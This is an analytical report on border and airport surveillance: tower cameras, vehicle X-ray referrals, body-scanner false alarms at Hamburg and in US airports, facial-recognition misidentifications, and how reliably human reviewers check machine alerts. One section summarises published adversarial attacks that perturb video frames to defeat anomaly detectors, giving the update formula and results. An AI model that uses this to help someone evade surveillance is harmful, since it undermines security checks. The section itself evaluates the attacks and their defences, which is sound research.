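The towers are no better documented. FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* reports that CBP's commissioner told lawmakers four suppliers had passed an "autonomy test" involving border agents and outside validators, but it gives no pass mark or error rate. DHS plans to expand the network from 830 towers to 2,300 by 2034, according to EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the expansion. In September 2025, neither the tower programme nor the one developing the X-ray algorithms had department-approved goals for cost, schedule and performance, and neither had yet reached the stage at which DHS requires them, according to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026).

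Older sensors along US borders show why the figures matter. About 90% of responses to their alerts ended in false alarms, according to Nextgov's *IG* (2005), an article on a report by the department's inspector general. The sensors reacted to vibration and magnetism, and the report itself, DHS OIG (2005), explains that they could not tell people from animals, seismic activity or weather. Software that recognises animals should do much better, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the new towers.

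### Forty-three thousand referrals

The best public data concern vehicle X-rays, which officers still examine themselves. At some US land crossings, vehicles now drive through a scanner before reaching the inspection booth. Officers in a command centre look for anomalies in the image and tell the officer at the booth whether to refer the vehicle for closer inspection. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) gives the figures in this table, except for the last row, which follows from the two above it.

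| | Passenger vehicles | Commercial vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Share scanned at the southwest border, fiscal year 2024 | 8% | 27% |
| Referrals after a scan before the booth, fiscal year 2024 | almost 28,000 | over 15,000 |
| Seizures involving these scanners, May 2024 to May 2025 | 48 | 34 |
| Referrals per seizure | about 580 | about 440 |

The last row is a rough estimate because the two periods overlap by only a few months. Some referrals may also have led to discoveries that GAO doesn't count here, such as hidden people. Still, the overwhelming majority of the referred drivers were probably carrying nothing illegal.

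Most of these alarms are false because the base rate is so low, as with the watchlist at Holyhead, so they don't show that the officers are bad at reading the images. About 76 million passenger vehicles crossed the southwest border that year, and 8% of them, or about 6 million, were scanned. The 28,000 referrals were less than 0.5% of those scans. (The 6 million include vehicles scanned after a referral, so the true share is somewhat higher.)

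Scans lead to more finds when officers have already picked out the vehicles. Large scanners of all kinds at land crossings contributed to more than 8,400 finds of contraband or hidden people in five years, about 1,700 a year. The scanners in front of the booths contributed to 82 seizures in about a year. But scanning everyone can catch people whom officers would not have suspected. At Calexico, California, one scan in a lane for trusted travellers led to about 200 pounds of methamphetamine.

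An algorithm set at the 99th percentile would flag about 60,000 of the 6 million scans, more than twice the 28,000 that officers referred. In 2021 Congress told CBP to plan for scanning every vehicle. At that scale, the same threshold would flag about 760,000 passenger vehicles a year at the southwest border alone. To keep referrals at 28,000, CBP would have to flag only about one vehicle in 2,700, and a threshold that strict would miss more contraband.

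No one knows how many loads the officers miss. CBP set three main performance measures for its scanners in 2015. One is the share of time the scanners are in working order, which averaged 90% in 2024 against a target of 95%. The other two concern how much high-risk or targeted cargo CBP inspects, but current CBP officials told GAO they were unsure what these two measures meant. CBP has agreed to define its measures more clearly in new contracts, according to Benedict (2026), in *Border Security*. But none of the three is an error rate, so even clearer definitions would not show how often a scan leads to a needless search or misses drugs.

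### What a pattern could do to the alarm

Clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector should also hide them from anomaly software that analyzes only the people the detector finds. The garment tests did not cover this, though, and software that scores the whole frame might still flag the scene.

A pattern could also lower the anomaly score directly. Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025), in *FrameShield*, came closest to testing this, with edited video files instead of clothes. The systems they attacked do not rebuild images. They learn from videos that carry a label for the whole recording, normal or abnormal, and then give each frame a score. The attack uses the same kind of calculation as the printed glasses, repeated a thousand times:

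new frame = old frame + y × step × sign(effect of each pixel on the score)

where y is +1 for normal frames, to raise their scores, and −1 for abnormal ones, to lower them.

The table gives the percentage chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 50. For each set of videos, the first two columns show the undefended method that did best without an attack, and the last two show the team's defended system.

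| Videos | Best undefended method | Same method under attack | Defended system | Defended system under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway (UCSD Ped2) | 98.7 | 5.8 | 97.1 | 81.3 |
| Campus (ShanghaiTech) | 98.1 | 8.4 | 89.5 | 87.1 |
| Road traffic (TAD) | 92.9 | 3.0 | 85.1 | 77.2 |
| Crime (UCF-Crime) | 88.0 | 8.2 | 80.2 | 78.7 |
| Mixed scenes (MSAD) | 86.8 | 6.5 | 78.9 | 76.2 |

The attack nearly reversed the undefended systems' rankings, so that normal frames almost always scored higher than abnormal ones. It changed each colour value by at most half a unit on a scale of 255. A pattern that faint would be lost in printing, so nobody could wear it. Ordinary video files could not record it either, because they store colour values as whole numbers. The attacker also needs full access to the model and control over every pixel of the video. The experiment is good evidence that these models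 are fragile, but weak evidence that a shirt could fool them.

An earlier study, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems* (2022), acknowledges that surveillance systems are hard to access because they are usually private. Its attack therefore relied on a cyber-attack, and it increased false alarms.

A strange pattern could also raise its wearer's score, because a network that has learned to rebuild images of ordinary coats will probably do badly with a coat covered in computer-generated blobs. If the coat fills a tenth of the image and its error is five times the usual one, the average error rises by 40%, which may be enough to cross the threshold. A carnival costume or a traditional dress that was rare in the training images could have the same effect.

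The same garment might therefore hide its wearer from one system and cause another to flag them. No published test seems to have measured either effect with worn clothes and anomaly-detection software. A plain coat seems safer for a traveller who wants to go unnoticed by a system they know nothing about.

Research on X-ray images has come closer to real-world conditions. *X-Adv* (2023) showed that physical objects can mislead machine-learning detectors of prohibited items. Those detectors look for specific items, so the result doesn't directly apply to anomaly detection. It also didn't come from a border scanner.

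### The price of a defence

Nafez and colleagues protected their system by training it on attacked videos. To give it enough examples, they distorted moving parts of normal videos and labelled the distorted frames as abnormal. The defended system did well under attack, but without an attack it did about 8 points worse than the best undefended method on four of the five sets.

They call a slight loss of this kind an acceptable trade-off, but it may be larger than it looks. Their measure averages over all possible thresholds, whereas an operator has to choose one. If the scores of normal and abnormal frames follow bell curves of equal width, the share of abnormal frames caught at a false alarm rate of 1% is

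share caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(A) − 2.33)

where A is the figure from the table as a fraction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the crime videos, the undefended method's 88.0 works out at about 25% of abnormal frames caught, and the defended system's 80.2 at about 13%. Real scores won't follow the curves exactly. But the defence could cost the operator half of the detections on an ordinary day, in return for protection against an attack that nobody may ever attempt.

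Both systems also did much worse on a harder test, in which every video contained an incident and they had to identify the frames that showed it. On the crime videos, the best undefended method scored 69.3 and the defended system scored 60.1. On the traffic videos, the defended system scored 50.9, about the same as guessing.

Newer towers have another form of protection because they combine cameras with radar and laser ranging. Officers also combine methods when they inspect vehicles, following up an anomaly with dogs, density meters or small cameras before they take a vehicle apart. These checks spare many innocent drivers from having their vehicles dismantled after a false alarm, although the drivers still lose time.

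### Who looks at the rest

According to Just Security, DHS has classed some of its AI tools as having no impact on rights because a person checks the output. Just Security objects that people tend to defer to automated results. DHS is working on rules for the risk of bias in AI, but GAO reports that the department has none covering all the technology it uses to detect and observe people.

Reviewers are also in short supply. Officials in all four regions with the new vehicle scanners told GAO they did not always have enough staff to use them fully, and at one crossing some scanners were idle during GAO's visit. On the Canadian border, CBP has had trouble filling specialist jobs watching the tower cameras, according to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026). Texas tried using volunteers in 2006, when it put live border video online and invited the public to watch, but visits to the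 site dropped steadily over the next three years, according to Washington Technology.

*The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* (2019) warns that an attacker could effectively disable such a system by driving up its false positives. Operators who face too many alarms may raise the threshold or stop paying attention, and either response increases missed detections.

Human review corrects false alarms much better than misses. Officers can notice what an algorithm missed if it only highlights suspicious areas and they still look at every scan, but not if they look only at the scans it flags. CBP describes its algorithms as assistance for officers, but it also wants the algorithms to reduce the time spent reviewing low-risk traffic, which could move it towards having officers look only at flagged scans.

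To measure misses, CBP could send test vehicles with hidden dummy loads through the scanners and count how many it catches, with and without the algorithm. At the same time, it could count how many ordinary vehicles the algorithm flags, and publish both rates for the same threshold. Searching a random sample of unflagged vehicles would help much less. Even if 3,000 searches found nothing, by the rule of three the rate of missed loads could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 76,000 loads a year among the southwest border's passenger vehicles.

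## Body scanners and the travellers they stop by mistake

Body scanners are part of airport security screening, not passport control. They check whether a traveller seems to have something hidden under their clothes, not who the traveller is. Like the vehicle X-rays, they flag what looks unusual, but their false alarms are much better documented. In a ten-month trial at Hamburg airport, false alarms stopped more than half of all passengers.

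### What counts as unusual on a body

A millimetre-wave scanner sends weak radio waves over the body. The waves pass through clothing and bounce off objects, and a computer builds a three-dimensional image from the reflections. Doug McMakin, who led the technology's development, told the US newsroom ProPublica in 2011 that the scanner can mistake sweat for an object because water also reflects the waves. Several layers of cloth can also block the waves and cause an alarm.

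At first, officers in a separate room examined the scanner images. After protests about "virtual strip searches", Congress required the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, to replace this review with automatic software. According to GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014), all the scanners had the software by June 2013. It draws a box on a generic outline of a body, and an officer pats down the marked area.

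The manufacturer, L-3 (now L3Harris), keeps the algorithm confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much it relies on a learned model of normal bodies. But officers at one airport told GAO that anything different from the algorithm's standard triggers an alarm, which is consistent with such a model.

Until 2023, scanners compared each passenger with either a male or a female standard, which an officer chose at a glance by pressing a blue or pink button. The female standard included breasts and the male standard a penis, as ProPublica explained in 2019. A transgender woman scanned as female could therefore set off an alarm at the groin, and a short-haired woman mistaken for a man could set one off at the chest. Thick braids, turbans, prostheses, baggy clothes and sequins also cause alarms. The front pocket of one archaeologist's cotton shirt repeatedly set off the scanner in Detroit.

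Software replaced the people who viewed scanner images in order to protect passengers' privacy. Better software would need many thousands of scans of ordinary passengers, but airport machines don't save their images, also for privacy reasons.

A printed adversarial pattern would presumably make little difference to a body scanner, because the scanner's waves pass through cloth. A T-shirt with a built-in heater would be more likely to get its wearer searched.

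### Hamburg's 809,000 passengers

Germany's interior ministry tested two L-3 scanners with automatic software at Hamburg airport from September 2010 to July 2011. The table shows what happened to the 809,000 passengers.

| Outcome | Share of passengers |
|---|---|
| No alarm | 31% |
| Alarm, and officers found an object | 15% |
| False alarm from sweat, buttons or folds in clothing | 39% |
| False alarm because the passenger moved | 10% |
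| False alarm with no known cause | 5% |

The false alarms add up to 54% of all passengers. As a share of people who were carrying nothing, the rate was higher still. Leaving out the 15% with objects gives

0.54 / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 64%

if the 31% who set off no alarm really had nothing on them. Nobody checked, according to the opposition lawmakers whose questions appear in Deutscher Bundestag's *Erfolgloser Feldtest mit Körperscannern in Hamburg* (2011). The trial therefore measured false alarms on a huge sample and didn't measure misses at all.

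DW's *Technology trashed* (2011) describes the 15% as people with prohibited items in their pockets. In its answer to the lawmakers, the government said only that some of the objects were not allowed on board.

An alarm rate this high also makes a scanner hard to justify. The machines flagged 69% of passengers in total. Officers who picked 69% of passengers at random and searched them perfectly would find 69% of all hidden weapons, so a scanner has to find a larger share than that to be worth buying.

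L-3 suggested that staff had not been careful enough about making passengers remove belts and bulky sweaters and stand correctly. The ministry replied that it had trained its staff and given passengers a flier with those instructions. The government blamed the software and its own strict detection requirements, which generally cause more alarms. L-3 also said that countries got different results because they used different settings, so both sides agreed that the detection threshold mattered.

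Other trials produced lower rates, all of them reported by ProPublica:

| Test | Who or what judged the image | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 1996 | Newly trained screeners | 31% |
| The same images, 2000 | Early software, high sensitivity | 38.5% |
| The same images, 2000 | Early software, low sensitivity | 17% |
| Rome and Milan, 2011 | L-3's automatic software | 23% |
| Manchester, X-ray scanners | Not stated | below 5% |

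The Seattle images show the trade-off most clearly, because only the setting changed between the second and third rows. The lower setting more than halved the false alarms and presumably missed more weapons.

Manchester's figure comes from an airport spokesperson and covers more than 2.5 million people. X-ray scanners expose passengers to a small dose of radiation, and the European Union banned them from airports in 2011. France tested millimetre-wave scanners on more than 8,000 passengers and rejected them because of false alarms. It did not publish the rate, but said the software raised more false alarms than officers did.

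Germany did eventually introduce scanners. A later Bundestag paper cites a magazine's figure of around 50% for the error rate of the second generation, but gives no definition of an error.

### Who sets off the alarm

In US laboratory tests, the software also raised more false alarms than human viewers did. GAO reported in 2014 that the false alarm rate was higher for overweight and obese people than for people of normal weight, and higher for people wearing turbans or wigs. It could not publish the rates because the government treats them as sensitive.

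For GAO's *Aviation Security* (2022), auditors visited four airports and held 12 discussion groups with officers. In every group, officers said the machines often alarmed on transgender passengers, people in religious headwear or people with coarse hair. The officers had no reason to exaggerate a fault in their own equipment, but their impressions can't show how much alarm rates differ between passengers, and TSA had not collected the data needed to measure this.

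The Sikh Coalition told Congress in 2019 that Sikhs are virtually certain to face extra screening because of their turbans. Some wheelchair users can't use the scanner, so they need a pat-down every time and may have to wait for an officer of the same gender.

When ProPublica asked readers in 2019 about searches of their hair, 720 replied, including 311 who identified as black only and 313 as white only. The respondents were not a random sample, so the nearly equal numbers can't be used to estimate how often each group is searched. The replies are better evidence of how people feel about the searches. Most of the black women found them intrusive and felt singled out, while most of the white women considered them a minor annoyance or didn't mind. TSA would not say whether it had ever found a weapon in anyone's hair.

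A senior TSA official argued that the searches are not discriminatory because officers must pat down anyone who sets off an alarm, and added that she, a white woman, is patted down on every trip. Nelson took the opposing view in testimony to Congress, saying that a system that classifies nobody at the outset can still disproportionately harm black people. The two claims are compatible, because officers can apply one rule to everyone while the scanner flags some groups far more often. Better training for officers would not correct that.

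### What the checkpoint missed

In secret tests described in a report leaked in 2015, TSA officers missed nearly all the weapons and explosives that government investigators tried to get past them, according to ProPublica. News reports at the time put the total at 67 of 70 attempts, or 96%. Many false alarms might be tolerable if the system caught nearly every weapon, but it did not do so in these tests.

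This is a miss rate for the whole checkpoint, not for the scanner. For an object under someone's clothes,

share caught = P(scanner raises an alarm) × P(officer then finds the object)

so a good scanner is of little use if the pat-down is careless. The investigators were also trying to beat the system, and 70 attempts is a small number. Even so, the result shows that frequent alarms don't guarantee good detection.

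The formula also makes the false alarm figures harder to interpret. GAO points out that when an officer finds nothing after an alarm, either the scanner was wrong or the officer overlooked something. Some of the false alarms recorded at airports may therefore be correct alarms where the officer missed the item.

TSA runs drills in which staff carry dummy bombs through checkpoints. It could have learned more from them, but almost half of the airports with scanners reported no drill results for the scanners between March 2011 and February 2013. DHS OIG (2020) found that TSA still did not monitor whether scanners in use met its detection requirement.

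### One button instead of two

In March 2022, TSA (2022) announced new software that would work without the pink and blue buttons, and said Congress had provided $18.6 million for it. TSA's *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*, a page of advice for travellers, said the software would also halve the false alarm rate. TSA finished installing it at about 340 airports in June 2023.

The best evidence of its effect is in the updated online summary of GAO's *Aviation Security*. TSA officials said that about 52% of passengers received a pat-down in fiscal year 2022. In May and June 2023, the figure was about 27% on updated machines at about 20 airports. That is close to the promised halving, but the figures can include pat-downs that were not caused by false alarms, such as those of people who left something in a pocket. The 20 airports may also differ from the rest.

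TSA (2024) says that the update "significantly reduces false alarms, enhances accuracy and reduces pat-downs". Better software can do all of this, as the German government noted after Hamburg, but a less sensitive setting would also reduce pat-downs. TSA keeps the detection rates from before and after the update secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

A preliminary test at two airports found that the new software initially led to more pat-downs of the groin. TSA officials told GAO that they had fixed this and that later tests found no statistically significant increase. As with the police software at Holyhead, the lack of a statistically significant increase doesn't prove there was none.

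The scanners still react to sweat. A TSA spokesperson quoted in *Why sweating might get you pulled aside at airport security* (O'Hare, 2025) explained that moisture can change the density of clothing. According to GAO, by 2024 TSA had taken steps to record why passengers needed extra screening and planned to analyse the results. No figure more recent than the 27% seems to be public.

TSA used to assign pat-downs to an officer of the gender that the traveller presented as. Since February 2025, it has assigned them by the "biological sex" of both traveller and officer, according to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press. On its face, the new rule requires a man to search a transgender woman. Officers in Fort Lauderdale demanded that a traveller submit to such a search in 2017, when it was against the rules.

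The same policy bars transgender officers from doing pat-downs, and one of them is challenging it in *Mittereder v. Mullin et al Amended Complaint* (2026). So although the scanner no longer relies on a passenger's sex, the pat-down after an alarm depends on it more rigidly than before.

### Seven hundred pat-downs a day

An L-3 vice-president who had watched the scanners at an airport in Washington told ProPublica that resolving an alarm was "a very quick check". The Hamburg figures can be used to test whether false alarms really cause so little trouble.

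The trial lasted 308 days, so each of the two scanners handled about 1,300 passengers a day. At the measured rate, that meant

1,300 × 0.54 ≈ 700

pat-downs per scanner per day of people who had nothing on them. If each took one minute, they would occupy officers for almost 12 hours.

The number of pat-downs per real threat depends on how rare threats are. Suppose that one passenger in a million carries a weapon or bomb under their clothes. A single scanner would then encounter one about every two years. The next table gives the number of false alarms for each threat found:

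false alarms per threat found = share of passengers falsely flagged / (base rate × share of threats caught)

| Share of threats caught | 54% falsely flagged (Hamburg) | 23% falsely flagged (Italy) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 540,000 | 230,000 |
| Half | 1.1 million | 460,000 |
| 3 in 70, as in the 2015 tests | 12.6 million | 5.4 million |

The assumed base rate is probably too high for bombs. TSA screens more than two million people a day, so that rate would mean about two attackers a day in the United States alone. If attackers were a tenth as common, every number in the table would be ten times as large.

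Each false alarm still cost little. The German government put the cost of screening staff for the whole trial at about €587,000, so even if staff had spent all their time on the roughly 437,000 false alarms, each would have cost about €1.34. Passengers waited only 28 seconds on average before the scan, although Hamburg spread them over ten lanes to avoid queues. The government still gave low throughput as a reason for not adopting the scanners.

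TSA acknowledged that false alarms could raise its annual staffing costs, but it had not studied by how much. GAO recommended in 2014 that TSA collect the data to find out, but GAO (2014) lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented.

The claim is weakest for people whom the scanner stops repeatedly. A traveller who makes ten return trips a year goes through security 20 times. At the 27% rate reported for updated machines at some US airports, they would expect about five pat-downs, but someone whose hair or turban always sets off the alarm would have 20. For some people, even a single alarm has serious consequences. Terra Fox, a transgender woman, told ProPublica that two male officers in Albuquerque instructed her to pull down her leggings and show them her genitals, and that the screening made her miss her flight. TSA says it does not conduct strip searches.

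A fair estimate also has to count the people who are searched less because of scanners. The archaeologist with the troublesome shirt has two artificial knees, which always set off metal detectors, so she generally prefers the scanner. A scanner alarm also usually leads to a search of one area instead of the whole body.

Scanning fewer low-risk people can also reduce false alarms. Jacobson (2026), in *Bigger isn't always better when it comes to airport security*, compares excessive screening to using a machete on a peanut shell. Jacobson helped design PreCheck, TSA's programme of lighter checks for passengers it has vetted in advance. Such a programme reduces pointless searches without making the scanner less sensitive. But it helps only those who join and qualify, and a passenger in a turban who still has to go through the scanner is as likely as before to set it off.

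## What happens to a traveller who is wrongly flagged

In 2025, US immigration officers in Oregon detained a woman and tried to identify her with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photo of a face with government records. The app returned two different names, both wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" answer about a person's immigration status, and that officers should trust that answer over a birth certificate.

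ICE and CBP officers use the Mobile Fortify app away from checkpoints. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed that its face matching relies on a system ordinarily used when people enter or leave the country. Unlike staff at a boarding gate, an officer in the street has no short list of expected passengers, and the person may be badly lit or missing from the records. A WIRED investigation, quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, found that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street. By one estimate, officers had used it more than 100,000 times, but there seems to be no public figure for how often it was wrong.

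The woman arrested in Oregon was already in custody when the app returned the two wrong names, so they didn't cause her arrest. Officers had followed a van whose registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. The first search produced only a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. In February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ruled that ICE's warrantless arrests in Oregon were probably unlawful, and noted that only fingerprints could have established who she was. The government has appealed, according to *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* (Yoder, 2026).

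The app can also end a stop that officers should never have made. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* reports that agents in Chicago stopped a man named Gutiérrez, who had no identification on him, and accepted that he was telling the truth after photographing his face. But a person can't refuse the scan, according to *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a fact sheet by the legal campaign group Just Futures Law. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE also plans to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies.

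The consequences can be much worse when police treat a match as proof. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports on a woman who spent six months in jail. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota had no evidence to support the match. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, reports that officers in Jacksonville, Florida, also wrongly arrested people after treating possible matches as sufficient grounds.

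Accurate face recognition doesn't protect a traveller from other kinds of mistaken identity. In August 2026, three ICE agents handcuffed John Phillips, a US citizen, as he boarded a flight in Atlanta. He had already passed an identity check and facial recognition. The man they wanted had the same name and birthday, according to *US citizen detained by ICE at Atlanta Airport as he boarded flight* (Webb, 2026). About five minutes later, the agents found Phillips's Georgia ID and showed him a photo of the other man, who Phillips said looked nothing like him. Comparing the photo with Phillips's face before handcuffing him might have prevented the arrest.

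### How well officers compare faces

Most people are poor at comparing strangers' faces, so having a person check every match is less reliable than it sounds. Agencies usually cite this check in response to worries about false alerts.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had Australian passport officers compare people standing in front of them with photos on a screen. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the correct ones. In a further test, they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their training or years of service.

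Suppose that passport gates send 1,000 rightful passport holders to an officer. If the officers judged by the face alone and made the same errors as in the experiment, they would wrongly doubt

1,000 × 0.06 = 60

of them. The real figure could be higher, since a gate tends to refer people whose photos are poor or old. It could also be lower, because officers at a border can examine the passport, ask questions and sometimes take fingerprints.

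A watchlist alert is harder to judge because the software has already picked out someone who resembles a wanted person. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied a similar task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Participants looked for a person among the most similar faces that software found in a passport database, and made errors more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so selection and thorough training can help.

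### How the computer's answer sways the reviewer

Reviewers also know what the software has decided, which influences their own judgement. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photos showed the same person. Some first saw a decision attributed to a computer or another person, which moved their ratings by a full step on the scale regardless of the source.

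The volunteers still told faces apart as well as they did without a label, so they hadn't stopped looking. But a "same" label made them accept a match on weaker resemblance.

*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments on whether people can correct a facial recognition system's mistakes. Participants saw the decisions of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. They were more accurate with this help than alone, but less accurate than the system by itself. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even with pairs of faces that people normally judge correctly.

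Fussey and Murray (2019), in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, counted 42 alerts that officers reviewed during the trials. The officers rejected 16 and decided to act on the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 had been misidentified.

If all 16 rejected alerts were false, the officers faced at least 30 false alerts and let 14 of them through:

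14 / (16 + 14) ≈ 47%

The sample is small, and the software was older and raised far more false alerts than today's. But better software doesn't necessarily make the remaining false alerts easier to reject, because they may involve the closest lookalikes. The review was worthwhile, but it prevented only about half of the mistaken stops.

A second reviewer should help, provided that the two work separately. If each lets through 47% of false alerts and their errors are independent, both will let through

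0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 22%

In practice, two reviewers' errors will overlap because both see the same two similar faces. The second review helps even less if the second reviewer knows that the first has accepted the match. Fingerprints are a better second check because they don't depend on the face.

### From an alert to a stop at a British port

The procedures for Holyhead require two officers to review each alert. A police officer compares the images first and passes any match to an immigration officer, who checks it. If both agree that the images match, another immigration officer approaches the passenger to establish their identity, nationality and right to be in the country. The Home Office states that an alert must never lead automatically to a stop.

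The Home Office's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that a false match could still lead to a stop or an arrest. It rates the impact of misidentification as high and the likelihood as low. Officers can check immigration records and fingerprints, which should clear most innocent people quickly. They also stop anyone travelling with the person, so one false alert can delay a whole family. None of the Holyhead deployments up to February 2026 produced a false alert, so nobody yet knows how these rules work for a wrongly flagged passenger.

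Officers should normally make further checks before they detain anyone. But if a passenger doesn't cooperate, the procedures allow an officer to make an arrest first and check afterwards, provided the officer honestly believes this is necessary. Someone who is frightened, or angry at being mistaken for a criminal, may therefore be treated more harshly than someone who stays calm. Failing to prove one's identity is not in itself an offence, and officers must have a lawful basis for any action they take.

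The police delete the personal data from an alert within 24 hours. This protects passengers from a permanent record, but it could also make it difficult to complain, because the image that caused the stop may no longer exist when a passenger seeks advice two days later. The Home Office keeps anonymous data on false alerts to look for bias, but this doesn't help that passenger.

### A covered face as a reason for suspicion

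At Holyhead, avoiding the camera is not enough to justify further inquiry, but the procedures have no specific rule for someone who walks past it with a covered face. Police have treated covering the face as suspicious before. In early 2019, a man in Romford, east London, pulled his clothing over his face as he passed a facial recognition camera. Officers stopped him, photographed him and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

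An invented example shows how weak a clue a covered face is. Suppose that ten of 100,000 passengers are wanted and that five of them cover their faces. Suppose also that 2% of the others do so because of illness, religion, cold weather or fashion. Then

share of covered passengers who are wanted = 5 / (5 + 2,000) ≈ 0.25%

or about one in 400. Wanted people are 25 times as likely as others to cover their faces in this example, yet officers who stopped everyone with a covered face would still stop 400 innocent people for each wanted one they found.

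Whether officers may ask a traveller to uncover depends on the location. At passport control, officers have to confirm who the traveller is, so they can ask anyone to show their face, whatever the reason for covering it. A headscarf that leaves the face visible need not be a problem, and international passport standards allow countries to accept religious or medical head coverings in photos.

The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border checks, requires officers to respect travellers' dignity and forbids discrimination on grounds including religion and disability. Non-EU travellers sent for a more thorough check can ask for it to be done in private if there are facilities. A woman who wears a face veil can therefore ask to be checked away from the queue.

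Away from passport control, whether someone can be made to uncover their face can depend on why they covered it. Section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets police in England and Wales order someone to remove an item if they reasonably believe the person is wearing it wholly or mainly to conceal their identity. Police can use this power only where a senior officer has authorised it. On its wording, it doesn't cover a medical mask worn because of an infection, a religious veil or a scarf worn for fashion.

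An officer can't tell from a garment why someone is wearing it. An adversarial pattern on a scarf may look just like a fashion print, and someone who buys an "anti-surveillance" jumper may want only to make a political point. The fairest first step is to ask every flagged traveller to uncover their face, then take another picture and check the passport. If bandages or a recent operation make the face unusable, the officer can use fingerprints or other documents instead. A traveller who uncovers their face and proves to be the passport's owner has given no further cause for suspicion, whatever is printed on their clothes.

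### The record that may cause the next stop

A traveller may spend only minutes with an officer and still have a record that affects later journeys. In the United States, much of this information goes into or through the Automated Targeting System, which CBP uses to decide who needs extra screening. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by the privacy group and three US citizens, describes how officers can add "lookout" records with photos of people they find suspicious. The system typically keeps records for 15 years, but can keep them for 75 years if it treats the person as a watchlist match.

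The three citizens had been watching immigration agents at work, and agents had scanned or photographed their faces or told them they were using facial recognition. All three then lost their Global Entry membership:

| Traveller | Membership lost after | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Nicole Cleland | 3 days | Not restored when the lawsuit began |
| Anna Walker | 5 days | Restored four days later, the day after a reporter asked about it |
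| Jacquelyn Ivey | 10 days | Restored by CBP's ombudsman more than three months later |

The women allege that the government identified them correctly and punished them for lawful observation, which they would still have to prove. Nobody alleges a false match. But the cases show how an encounter in the street could affect someone at an airport. CBP checks members' records continuously, even when they have no travel plans, so a false match that led to a harmful record could have the same result. Neither Walker nor Ivey has received confirmation that the government deleted the record that caused the problem.

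In a related lawsuit by observers of ICE in Maine, court records show that data ICE holds on people can feed into CBP's screening, according to Kimery (2026), *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. However, Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* reports that a judge refused to issue an emergency order because the observers had not shown that DHS kept a database of protesters or had entered them in one. ICE officials disavowed the agents' alleged threats and said they were considering discipline.

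Even a scan that clears someone may leave a record. Illinois alleges in another lawsuit that DHS keeps everything Mobile Fortify collects for 15 years, including data on US citizens, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. If so, the photo that helped to correct the mistake about Gutiérrez may stay on file for 15 years.

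### How a traveller can correct a mistake

US travellers who are repeatedly delayed can apply to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. DHS reviews their records and gives them a redress number to enter when they book flights, which helps distinguish them from a listed person with a similar name. The programme generally doesn't tell applicants whether they are on a watchlist, which makes errors hard to challenge. However, US citizens and permanent residents barred from flying can learn whether they are on the No Fly List. Because the programme deals with travel screening, it is poorly suited to someone misidentified elsewhere, such as in a car park.

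A 2023 DHS directive offered protection at an earlier stage by prohibiting officers from using a face identification as the sole basis for enforcement action. It also barred the department from using the technology to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. The Electronic Privacy Information Center alleges that DHS withdrew the directive in February 2025, shortly before it launched Mobile Fortify.

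In the EU, travellers can ask to see and correct their data in the Entry/Exit System, and the authorities must reply within 45 days. This helps with a wrong entry date or a photo attached to the wrong file, but is much too slow for someone about to miss a flight. In *Under watchful eyes* (2018), its study of EU databases, including the planned Entry/Exit System, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights warned that a false match is hard to rebut because officials trust biometrics. The experiments on reviewers support this concern. A border authority could reduce the problem by giving the traveller a written reason for the stop and having someone who hasn't seen the first decision review the case.

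### The EU's two-person rule and its border exception

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, nobody may act on a remote identification by a high-risk system, such as a watchlist camera, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover passport gates that only check whether a traveller matches their own passport.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The people most likely to face a watchlist search at a border may therefore lose the protection the rule was meant to provide. Some human oversight is still compulsory, but one officer can be enough. Holyhead, which is outside the EU, uses two reviewers anyway, but the second sees only matches the first has accepted, which is a weaker check than separate verification.

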